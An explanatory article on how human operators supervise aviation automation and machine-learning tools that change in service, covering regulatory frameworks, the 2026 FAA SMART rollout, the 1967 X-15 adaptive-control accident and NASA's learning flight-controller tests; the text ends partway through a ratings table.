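# Human operators and human performance when aviation AI learns during operation

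## Systems that learn in operation and the people who supervise them

Automation in aircraft and air traffic control has mostly behaved the same way from one approved change to the next. An autopilot, for example, follows the rules its engineers gave it until engineers replace them. A machine learning system derives its behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Its manufacturer can retrain it every few weeks, or build it to keep adjusting itself while aircraft are in the air. Its operators (the pilots, air traffic controllers and traffic managers who supervise it) stay responsible for the result, and they can supervise it well only if they have a fair idea of what it will do next. The subject belongs equally to the study of human performance (how well people do their task in given conditions) and to safety assessment (the structured analysis, done before a system is approved,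 of what can go wrong, how often and how badly).

Suppose a controller returns from three weeks' leave to a sector of high-altitude airspace she has worked for years. She has an advisory tool that identifies aircraft on course to pass too close together and suggests how to separate them. Before her leave, it nearly always suggested a turn, about eight minutes ahead, and its suggestions near thunderstorms were poor enough that she ignored them. Now it suggests climbs as often as turns, its suggestions come earlier, and the ones near storms look sensible. An email from the software team mentions "performance improvements". Nothing has broken, and the tool may well be better, but she does not know whether the old weakness is gone or now appears in situations she has not yet checked. Checking every suggestion may give her more work than she had without the tool, but accepting them all would mean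 relying on a system she no longer knows.

### Frozen systems, version updates and learning in operation

How a tool came to change affects what the controller can find out about it. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI", which is static once it enters service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. The FAA avoided the more common terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning because readers might take "on-line" to mean learning over an internet connection.

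Learned AI does not change after engineers have trained it, put it through safety checks and installed it. Its advice can vary with traffic and weather, but the same inputs produce the same output. The FAA gives ACAS X as an example of machine learning in a current aviation standard. ACAS X is the newer family of collision avoidance systems, which instruct a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its developers replaced logic built around set scenarios with risk models produced by machine learning. All of that learning took place during development, and its logic does not change in flight.

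A version update replaces one frozen system with another. The company records data from service, retrains the system offline, checks the result and installs it. Under the roadmap, each new version must go through its own safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often a company can issue one. Our controller has most likely encountered a version update. If so, the change has a date and a version number, and somebody tested the new version before she used it.

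A system that learns in operation changes its own behaviour based on data it meets while in use, so there is no fixed version to approve. The FAA says "it is not possible to qualify each version", and the safety case has to cover the learning process itself. The agency worries that such a system may adapt in a way that makes it worse, for instance by picking up a pattern that was a fluke or that holds only locally. If the controller's tool had been of this type, she could not have asked what changed on which date. It might have changed slightly every day, and colleagues who worked through those three weeks might have noticed less than she did, because they never met the whole change at once. If each sector ran its own copy, the tool in the next sector might by now behave differently from hers.

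Systems that learn in operation differ from automation that only moves tasks between person and machine. An autopilot that disconnects when its airspeed readings disagree returns control to the pilot abruptly, sometimes at a bad moment. Researchers have also built systems that take over some of a controller's tasks when traffic gets heavy and return them when it eases, which they often call "adaptive automation". In both cases the division of work changes from minute to minute, but the rules that govern it stay the same, so an operator can learn them once and still rely on them a year later.

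Regulators can clearly distinguish an update from continuous learning by whether someone checks each version. The difference can be much less clear to the operator, who may find a frozen system that its maker replaces every two weeks, with a one-line notice, as hard to keep up with as one that learns. A frozen system's performance can also decline without any change in the software if new routes or a different mix of aircraft take it outside the conditions it was trained for. Drift is a gradual change in performance caused by changes in either the system or its surroundings.

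### What supervision asks of people

The standard description of the operator's job comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who developed the idea of supervisory control from the 1960s onwards. A person gives instructions to a computer, which then runs the continuous loop of sensing and acting. A pilot who dials a new altitude into the autopilot and then watches the climb is a supervisory controller. Sheridan divided the work into planning the task, teaching the computer (meaning instructing or programming it), monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. In this scheme, the person does the learning. The computer follows the person's most recent instructions, and the person understands it better over time because the way it works stays the same.

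Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation undermines people's ability to supervise it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also check that the automation is working properly and take over when it is not. Manual skill fades without practice, but operators have to take over in abnormal situations, which call for more skill than usual. Their knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing what follows. An operator who has been watching rather than controlling also needs time to work out the current state of the process before responding sensibly.

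People have difficulty monitoring systems when very little happens. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance that found even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour in these conditions. Also, if an organisation installs a computer because it makes a decision better or faster than a person, the person can hardly check that decision in real time by the same method. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems, which seldom need a human, may need the most spending on training.

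Bainbridge's argument shows where risk tends to remain after automation, not that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. Airline accident rates fell over the same decades in which cockpit automation spread. Aviation authorities have largely accepted her argument. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, warns in its guidance on human performance that automation can turn a person from an active controller into a monitor, a role that people "are not particularly good at". It adds that consistently good performance by a system can lead to over-reliance and erode skill. However, Bainbridge was writing about automation that stayed the same, where the danger is that operators forget how the process works. Operators who supervise a learning system can remember everything they knew about it and still be wrong,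 because the system has changed.

Researchers use four terms for what an operator brings to this job or needs in order to do it.

Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited mental capacity. It depends on experience as well as traffic, so a trainee may find ten aircraft overwhelming when an experienced controller would find twenty easy. Automation does not reliably lower workload. ICAO notes that automated systems can reduce it in phases that were already quiet and increase it in fast-moving, time-critical ones.

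The American engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving the relevant things in the environment, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do shortly. A controller may see two aircraft on the display, recognise that they are converging, and foresee that they will be too close in six minutes. When the environment includes an automated system, projection includes foreseeing what that system will do next.

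The operator bases that projection on a mental model, a working idea of what the system does, when it fails and what it will do next. Mental models are usually incomplete. The controller in the example could not have described her tool's algorithm, but she knew it performed poorly near thunderstorms, which was among the most useful things for her to know about it.

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. People who rely on a system too much will miss its errors, and those who rely on it too little will reject good advice and do unnecessary work. The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI because it wants pilots to treat such systems as equipment, not as colleagues they could reason with. ICAO uses the word and asks that displays give people enough information about the system to calibrate their trust. The two positions are compatible if trust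 means only how much a person relies on a device, as one might trust a fuel gauge.

### How much the system does by itself

How much this matters depends partly on what the system may do without human approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI in aviation into four levels according to the relationship between the system and its human user. The table below lists the levels as EASA (2026) described them in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The right-hand column illustrates them with software that deals with aircraft on conflicting paths.

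| Level | EASA's name | What it could mean for traffic conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Software gathers and analyses traffic data. No controller works with it directly and no decision depends on it. |
| 1 | AI augmentation and assistance | The tool points out a conflict or suggests a turn, and the controller decides. |
| 2 | Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | The tool issues the turn itself while the controller oversees it. |
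| 3 | Advanced automation | The tool separates traffic with limited or no human intervention in real time. |

The levels describe who does what, but not whether the system changes in use, so a Level 1 tool might learn every day and a Level 3 system might not learn at all. The level still affects the consequences of a change. When a Level 1 tool changes without warning, the likely result is a strange suggestion that a person can decline. At Level 2, the system may already have sent a strange instruction to the aircraft by the time the controller notices.

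In the same paper, EASA says AI differs from conventional software in several ways, including its sensitivity to model updates and operators' tendency to trust its output too much or too little. It adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough for adequate oversight. The person needs a workable role, with training, alerts, and a means of overriding the system and recovering from its failures.

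### How learning alters the operator's role

Learning in operation changes that role in at least three ways. The case for each rests mainly on reasoning about mechanisms rather than on direct evidence. Frequent version updates raise the same three issues to a lesser degree.

The most direct effect is that the operator's mental model goes out of date, which can happen even when the system improves. In a hypothetical case, the controller's tool handles 1,000 conflicts a month, 900 in clear weather and 100 near storms, and at first gives good advice 90 per cent of the time in both. After a period of learning, it gives good advice in 96 per cent of the clear-weather cases but only 60 per cent of the storm cases. Good advice rises from 900 to 924 cases a month, so the overall score improves. But a controller who had come to rely on the tool near storms is now four times as likely to receive bad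 advice there, and she has no reason to suspect it.

If the operator meets two storm conflicts in a shift, she will meet ten in five shifts. In those ten she should expect one bad suggestion from the old tool and four from the new one, and she would probably notice the difference by the end of the week. But if the tool changes again within the week, her evidence describes a system that no longer exists. Calibrated trust depends on the operator learning faster than the system changes, at least in the situations that matter, and dangerous situations tend to be rare. ICAO uses the term "automation surprise" for when a system behaves differently from what its user expects. A surprise from fixed automation at least teaches the operator what to expect, because the automation will do the same thing next time.

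The operator's own actions may also become training data. The FAA expects that designers will record data from service to train later versions, and a system that learns in operation would use such data directly. An obvious signal for an advisory tool is whether the controller accepted its suggestion. But she may have accepted it because she thought it was the best available, because she thought it was mediocre but safe, or because she was too busy to look for anything better, and the log records the same acceptance in each case. If the tool treats every acceptance as approval, it will offer more of what people accept under pressure, and they will accept more of it because it has become familiar. Refusals are ambiguous too, since a controller may turn down a good suggestion because a pilot has just reported turbulence over the radio, which the tool has no access to.

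A system that learns during operation can use corrections from skilled people, which are among the best data a designer could get, but it also changes those people's jobs. In Sheridan's account, teaching the computer is a deliberate act. A controller whose clicks feed a learning system, however, is teaching it all day, perhaps unknowingly, and her habits when she is tired on a night shift may shape the advice a colleague receives the following week. If she knows she is teaching it, she may start to choose her responses partly for their effect on the tool, which distracts her from the aircraft.

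Authority can also shift from the controller to the system without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a rule might let a system act by itself whenever it calculates at least a 95 per cent chance that its solution is correct, and require it to ask the controller otherwise. At the time of approval, 20 per cent of cases pass that threshold. As the system learns, its calculated probabilities rise, and a year later 70 per cent pass, although the rule has not changed. The controller, who used to decide 80 per cent of cases, now decides 30 per cent, and these are the ones that are hardest for the system. The leftover tasks Bainbridge described now make up more of the controller's work, and the controller gets less practice at ordinary ones.

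A purely advisory tool can produce a less visible version of the same shift. If its advice becomes good enough that people accept nearly all of it, a system classed as Level 1 works much like a Level 2 system in practice. This matters for responsibility, which the FAA holds passes from the human operator to the system's designer as automation takes over a task. The FAA also holds that designers must state which duties belong to people. ICAO holds that people who remain responsible for a task must have the authority, information and controls to carry it out. Applying either principle requires knowing, on a given day, which tasks people do and which the system does. Fallback capacity, the amount of traffic that people can handle safely once the AI is withdrawn, may also fall as people settle less of the traffic themselves.

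A frozen system is not always the safe choice. If the traffic changes and the system does not, its advice gets worse, and the operator's understanding of it becomes outdated, though for a different reason than with a system that keeps learning. The FAA sees an advantage in frequent offline updates, because data from service can quickly expose a defect and show how urgent the repair is. Unlike continuous learning, an update gives the operator a point in time when someone can test the new behaviour and tell people about it.

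### Where things stand in late 2026

Regulators have concentrated on frozen systems. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA called safety assurance methods for learning AI "a lower priority" and said more research was needed before focused work could begin. It expected the field to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years, until after mid-2027. Even for frozen systems, it thought agreed methods for the most safety-critical uses might take three to five years. These timelines make it improbable that a US airliner will carry an approved system that learns in flight in 2026, but the roadmap doesn't list approvals or cover other countries' authorities, so it can't rule out such a system everywhere. Where the FAA does mention a system that is "allowed to learn over time", it is describing maintenance software that compares a component's readings with a computer model of the same component and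 signals a need for repair when the two diverge.

The most prominent new AI tool in air traffic management, the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories system (SMART), advises planners. It began limited operations on 21 September 2026 with flights at the three large airports around Washington, D.C. On 10 November the FAA announced its extension to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that SMART uses 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. It then points planners to flights they could reroute before congestion builds. The FAA also wants to use it to coordinate schedules before departure. Its stated purpose is to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve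 safety, as FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* noted at the launch.

FAA specialists in Washington review the data from SMART and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities concerned. Local managers there decide whether to act, and controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, builds SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. Its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision" and that the tool is for traffic managers.

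On that description, SMART would fall under EASA's Level 1, although EASA has no authority over it. The chain of review is a safeguard, since a bad forecast has to get past several people before it affects a flight. But it may also make it harder for a local manager to reject a recommendation, because two groups of specialists have already approved it. A manager who wants to reject one needs to understand the tool well enough to judge when its forecast is likely to be wrong.

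Critics doubt that the FAA has given people that understanding. The controllers' union told NPR at the launch that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the tool "mere days in advance or not at all", as FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reported. This is second-hand testimony from political opponents of the administration, but it is specific, and it concerns the time people need to form a mental model of the system before depending on it.

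A separate group of 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine how the FAA assessed SMART's risks. Their letter of 13 October, described in MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, also asks whether the agency has measurable standards for safety and reliability and a process for continuously monitoring performance. The signatories feared that the tool might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That fear fits chatbots better than SMART, which uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*. But a predictive model can still forecast congestion in the wrong place.

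Officials answer that the system went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessment before it expanded, as Davis also reports. Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". The published evidence is slight. The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in its first fifty days, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the figures cover only the rerouted flights. They don't measure how often the advice was wrong, how often local managers declined it, or how it affected anyone's workload.

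The timetable has drawn criticism too. At the launch Duffy spoke of a "slow roll" and suggested that travellers might not notice much by Christmas. The lawmakers' October letter referred to a planned 90-day evaluation, as Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. If the evaluation began on launch day, it would have run until 20 December, nearly six weeks after the national expansion. On 24 November two dozen House Democrats called SMART "largely untested" and asked for the data behind its validation. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that they also cited accounts of retaliation against FAA employees who had raised safety concerns, and asked what would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. Their letter mentioned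 a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion, but an FAA telecommunications fault caused it. Officials and Air Space Intelligence deny any link with SMART, according to WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*.

Whether SMART is frozen, regularly updated or learning is harder to establish. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* reports that SMART continuously updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change. This describes new data passing through a model, which can happen whether or not the model itself changes, just as a weather forecast changes every morning while the forecasting program stays the same. In the interview that KUNR carried, Buckendorf discussed data sources and the role of traffic managers, but not how his company retrains the model, how often it does so, or who tests a new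 version before traffic managers receive it. Ryan and Pope do not mention these matters either. Their absence from news coverage does not show that the FAA or the company has withheld the information. The FAA's 2024 roadmap does not provide it either, because the roadmap expressly excludes AI that serves the efficient use of airspace, which is SMART's purpose.

According to FedScoop, the FAA said in a fact sheet that it will add functions to the platform while it continues testing and training staff. Traffic managers at the 22 centres will therefore almost certainly work with a tool that differs from the one they first learned, whether or not its model ever learns from them.

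## The 1967 X-15 accident and its self-adjusting flight controls

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound and as high as 354,200 feet. On 15 November 1967 the third of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, broke up in a dive and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. He was the programme's only fatality (Jenkins, 2023). The X-15-3 was the only one of the three with the MH-96, a Honeywell control system that adjusted itself in flight. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the first and only aerospace accident to kill a crew member aboard a vehicle with such a system.

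The MH-96 used adaptive control, not machine learning. Its engineers wrote a fixed rule that adjusted a single number, the gain, in each axis of motion. The gain sets how strongly the system responds to an error, and it changed constantly during flight in response to signals the system encountered. Adams therefore supervised a system whose behaviour could change within seconds, and nobody checked the new setting before it took effect. Adaptive control and machine learning also share a history. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces early adaptive control to autopilot design, and notes that both fields have to balance finding out how a system behaves against controlling it well.

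### How the MH-96 set its gain

Control surfaces work by pushing against air, and the X-15 went from thick air to almost none and back in a flight of about twelve minutes. If the pilot commands the nose to rise at 5 degrees per second and it rises at only 4, the system moves the tail an extra half a degree at a gain of 0.5, or an extra tenth of a degree at a gain of 0.1. The larger correction may do almost nothing at 200,000 feet and far too much at 50,000. On the other two X-15s, the pilot selected the gain. The MH-96 had to find the highest usable gain by itself, without measuring the air.

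NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it did this. A feedback system with too much gain overcorrects, then overcorrects its own correction, and so begins to oscillate. The MH-96 used the first trace of that oscillation as its signal. It raised the gain until the control loop was trembling on the edge of instability, then kept the tremble below a preset size. In a 2008 reconstruction, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain as

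y = |G δ| − k

Here δ is the control system's output, and G is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability should first appear. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the oscillation counts, not its sign, and k is the size the designers tolerated. The gain goes down when y is positive and up when y is negative.

The method relied on oscillation at those frequencies always meaning too much gain, and on the filter always detecting it, but neither was true in practice. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, report that turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contained some of the same frequencies, so each could push the gain lower than it should have been. Pilots seldom noticed, because the aircraft handled acceptably in the atmosphere even at minimum gain.

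The gain could also go too high, which was more dangerous. The electronic signal had a maximum size, and a large, sustained command could hold it there. A small oscillation on top of that command then disappeared from the signal, so y stayed negative and the gain kept rising until the loop became unstable. The oscillation grew until the actuators were moving the tail surfaces at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Surfaces at that limit lag behind their commands, so each correction arrives late and helps to produce the next swing. The oscillation could then sustain itself, and as long as the electronics remained saturated, the system could not detect that it should lower the gain.

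The X-15 was especially vulnerable because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly lost roll control because pitch control had used all of the surfaces' available movement.

The MH-96 also used the average gain to switch on and off, automatically, the small rockets that turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail to work. High gain normally meant thin air, so the rockets came on when the gain rose to the 90 per cent level and went off when it fell to 60 per cent. A false drop in gain at high altitude would therefore disable the rockets when the pilot most needed them. NASA's engineers had met this problem in development, when a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to turn the rockets off for a moment. They filtered the signal and changed the switching logic to tolerate brief dips.

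### The flight

A B-52 bomber released Adams at 45,000 feet at 10:30:07. He was to climb to about 250,000 feet and carry out a full schedule of experiments. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the times of what followed. One experiment used a moving probe in a wingtip pod, which was operating for the first time on a high-altitude flight. A minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc and put noise into the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments. The noise also repeatedly lowered the MH-96's gain.

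At 10:31:34, with the lights still on, Adams switched his main attitude display to a mode for precise pointing, which pilots used only occasionally. He then rocked the wings for an experiment but banked further than planned, and the nose began drifting slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he told the ground that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, which he re-engaged within about five seconds. In the reconstruction by Dydek and colleagues, the nose was pointing about 15 degrees to the right by the top of the climb, at 266,000 feet. The ground told Adams at the time that the peak was about 261,000 feet.

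Above the atmosphere the automatic rockets were off except for brief periods. Thompson and Welsh found that, by bad luck, the rockets had just come back on each time Adams was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he moved the stick. He apparently recognised a control problem only after the peak. At 10:33:05 he switched to a separate left-hand stick that controlled the rockets directly. He then seems to have read the display as though it were in its normal mode, and his inputs turned the nose further from the direction of travel.

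The pilot described the controls as "squirrelly" at 10:33:39 and reported a spin 22 seconds later. Thompson and Welsh write that the spin began at 240,000 feet, with the aircraft at 90 degrees to its flight path. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and a speed near Mach 5.

Adams held the controls against the spin for most of its three turns, and it stopped at about 120,000 feet. The aircraft was now upside down in a 45-degree dive at Mach 4.7. His large commands and the fast rotation had hidden the oscillation that normally lowered the control system's gain, so the gain had climbed to its maximum. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began sweeping back and forth through 20 degrees at full speed. The saturated control loop kept the gain from falling as it should have when the air thickened, and Adams no longer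 had effective control in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds later, less than five minutes after the B-52 released him, the aircraft began to break up between 60,000 and 65,000 feet, under loads that reached 15 times the force of gravity vertically and 8 times sideways.

### A failed control system or a mistaken pilot

Some accounts blame the MH-96 for the accident. A photograph caption, Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, quotes a NASA report that attributes it to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". The last 24 seconds of the flight support this view. Adams had stopped the spin, but the MH-96 then caused an oscillation that Barshi and colleagues conclude destroyed the aircraft. But the oscillation does not explain why a hypersonic aircraft had been flying sideways at 240,000 feet.

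Dydek and colleagues tried to explain more of the flight by the behaviour of the control system. They built a simulated X-15 with a copy of the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a rapid roll, which they take to be the spin. Its gain also showed the self-sustaining oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive design and repeated the fault, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. They claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a design.

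That claim goes well beyond their evidence. Their model had an engine, two tail surfaces and a rudder, but no rockets for steering in thin air, and the intermittent loss of those rockets is central to Thompson and Welsh's account. An equation that corrected departures from the planned altitude and speed replaced the pilot, and the simulation had no display, so it couldn't reproduce a pilot misreading one. They also worked from the radio transcript because they believed no flight data from the crash were available, although in 1970 Thompson and Welsh had published traces from the flight. The simulation makes it plausible that a better control system would have prevented the final oscillation, but it can't show that the same system would have kept Adams from turning the aircraft sideways.

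*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) re-examines the accident using a design that allows for limits on how far a control surface can move. But the X-15's tail had reached a limit on how fast it could move. Later designs, such as the one in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019), allow for both limits.

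The other explanation is that Adams misunderstood what his aircraft was doing. His display had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues find that he responded as if it were in the wrong mode. This explains the sideways flight much better than the low gain does. But electrical noise had lowered the gain, so the automatic rockets, which would have resisted the change in heading, were off. A misread display also does not explain why the aircraft broke up after he had recovered from the spin.

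The accident board also considered vertigo, speculating that Adams was prone to disorientation. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* suggests that he may have played down how badly he suffered from it because pilots did not want to lose their flying status. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres. This does not rule out disorientation later in the flight, but by then he was dealing with several malfunctions at once, and they rate his workload as extremely high.

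Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams forgot the required step of disengaging the MH-96 when he changed to the left-hand stick. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. This omission connects the two explanations. It was a human error, but it was fatal only because the MH-96, still running in the background, could raise its own gain to the maximum.

The ground staff also misunderstood the aircraft's condition. Their data became erratic one minute after release, and one of them reported that Adams seemed to be having a control problem. But the flight controller told Adams by radio three times between 10:32:43 and 10:33:25 that he was looking good. Two seconds after Adams first reported the spin, the ground staff were asking him to put away an experiment. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft would very likely have survived if the ground staff had aborted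 the mission when the malfunctions first appeared.

### What Adams could see of the system

The MH-96's control panel was at the front of the cockpit, where the pilot could monitor it. Adams saw the computer and instrument warnings and knew when the dampers dropped out. Thompson and Welsh report that he had no indication that the automatic rockets had switched off. About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit meant to detect a failed gyroscope reacted to the rapid yaw as if it were a fault and cut out the yaw damping, and he had no indication of that either. There was also no sign in the cockpit that the final shaking came from the control system.

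The pilot could override the automatic switching of the rockets, lower the gain by hand or disengage the system. To do any of these, he had to know, within seconds and later under heavy loads, that the MH-96 was the problem, and the evidence he got from moving the stick suggested that it wasn't.

The MH-96 had also masked faults for years by compensating for them. Over its 65 flights, NASA counted two lasting failures that affected its performance and eight component failures that did not. Pilots detected only one of the ten. The system also held the aircraft at the rate of rotation the pilot commanded, which removed the usual changes in feel as speed fell. Thompson and Welsh write that the aircraft felt "completely solid" until it lost control. They attribute this to how the system handled commands, not to its changing gain, and a fixed-gain system could have had the same fault.

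Pilots had good reasons to rely on the MH-96. In NASA's report, a pilot calls the MH-96 aircraft vastly superior to the fixed-gain X-15s outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, and says he 
had enough confidence in the system to have time for "sightseeing". Thompson and Welsh, however, found that pilots tended to distrust the system at first and then came to value it, and that some distrusted it again after it had "bitten" them. A pilot who had flown dozens of good flights with the system had little experience of how it behaved when saturated, which was when its behaviour changed most.

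### What the inquiry recommended

Popular Science reports that the joint Air Force and NASA accident board recommended a heading indicator in the control room, fed by data from the aircraft, and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. NASA also gave ground staff a live display of the aircraft's attitude. With these two displays, ground staff could have seen the nose drifting away from the flight path and warned the pilot. The displays would not have shown that his rockets were off or that the gain was stuck at its maximum.

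Later reviewers identified causes that these measures did not address. Barshi and colleagues fault management for not requiring environmental tests of experimental equipment that it did not class as critical to flight, which allowed the arcing probe aboard. Thompson and Welsh did not blame the accident solely on the adaptive concept, but they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have coped with such conditions. They thought that faster actuators, or separate control surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation. They also advised designers to make sure an adaptive system offers distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one before accepting its complexity.

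The X-15 programme made eight more flights after the accident, all without the MH-96, because the crash had destroyed the only aircraft that carried it. NASA did not give up on adaptive control, however. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that an adaptive control system planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrowed concepts from the X-15.

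## NASA flight tests of controllers that learn in the air

In the 2000s NASA returned to self-adjusting flight controls, this time to help pilots land damaged aircraft. Its test pilots flew two series of trials at the Dryden Flight Research Center in California, first on a modified F-15 (the NF-15B) and later on a modified F/A-18. Software imitated damage such as a jammed tail surface, and the controller was meant to restore normal handling while the pilot flew. Both controllers learned within a single flight, over seconds or minutes. They compared the aircraft's motion with the motion it should have had, whereas the X-15's controller had raised its gain until the aircraft's controls began to tremble.

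### How the controllers learned

The flight computer ran a reference model, a short set of equations that calculates how an undamaged aircraft with good handling would respond to the pilot's stick. A learning rule used the difference between that response and the real one, called the error, to change one or more weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to quantities such as roll rate. A conventional controller that did not learn still provided most of the control, and the learning part added a correction to its commands.

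Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, give the simplest rule, which NASA flew on the F/A-18. In roll it has a single weight, θ, which changes at the rate

dθ/dt = Γ × P × B × (pₘ − p) × p

Here p is the aircraft's roll rate in degrees per second and pₘ is the roll rate of the reference model, so the term in brackets is the error. Γ is the learning rate, a positive number that the designers choose. B measures how strongly a command acts on the reference model, and P is a positive constant that the designers calculate from the reference model and a tuning value. The controller multiplies θ by p and adds the result to the roll acceleration it is commanding.

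Suppose the reference model rolls at 10 degrees per second and the damaged aircraft rolls at only 8. With invented values of 0.01 for Γ and 1 for both P and B, θ grows by 0.01 × 2 × 8 = 0.16 per second. If θ starts at zero, it reaches 0.016 after a tenth of a second, and the controller adds 0.016 × 8, or about 0.13 degrees per second squared, to the commanded roll acceleration. If the error lasted a full second, the controller would add about 1.3. As the aircraft rolls faster, the error shrinks and θ levels off.

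The mathematics behind the rule assumes that the error comes from a constant or slowly changing fault that θ can cancel. But the rule changes θ in the same way whatever causes the error. If another aircraft's wake presses on one wing and holds the error at 2 degrees per second, θ rises while the aircraft rolls one way and falls while it rolls the other, even though there is no fault to correct.

The NF-15B used the same principle with more weights. Its three neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, were far simpler than those in modern AI. Each multiplied a handful of inputs by weights and added up the results. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain that the computer updated each weight every 0.0125 seconds, using the error, the input that the weight multiplied and a term that damped the weight's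 growth. The computer ignored errors inside a "dead zone" so that the networks would not keep adjusting to trivial ones.

### Results on the NF-15B

In 2006 two NASA project pilots flew the NF-15B with two kinds of simulated failure. In one, the software made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how the canards, a pair of small surfaces ahead of the wings, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. In the other, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the control in both pitch and roll. Pulling back on the stick then produced only half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the aircraft rolled more than it pitched.

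The pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and kept a gunsight on a target turning at three times the force of gravity. In each task they made quick corrections and then tried to hold a precise position. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots have used since 1969 and which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1 to 3 (Level 1) mean the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. Ratings of 4 to 6 (Level 2) mean the pilot can do the task adequately, but the aircraft has faults that warrant improvement. Ratings of 7 to 9 (Level 3) mean the pilot cannot do the task adequately with tolerable effort.

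A second scale, from 1 to 6, rates pilot-induced oscillation, in which the aircraft keeps swinging because the pilot's corrections are out of step with its motion. A pilot who notices no undesirable motion gives a 1. A 4 means the aircraft oscillates, and a 5 means the oscillation grows.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports handling ratings from eight flights. The table shows the ratings for holding a precise position in formation with the left stabilator frozen. With no failure, both pilots rated the handling 2.

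| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Handling, learning off | Handling, learning on | Oscillation, learning off | Oscillation, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
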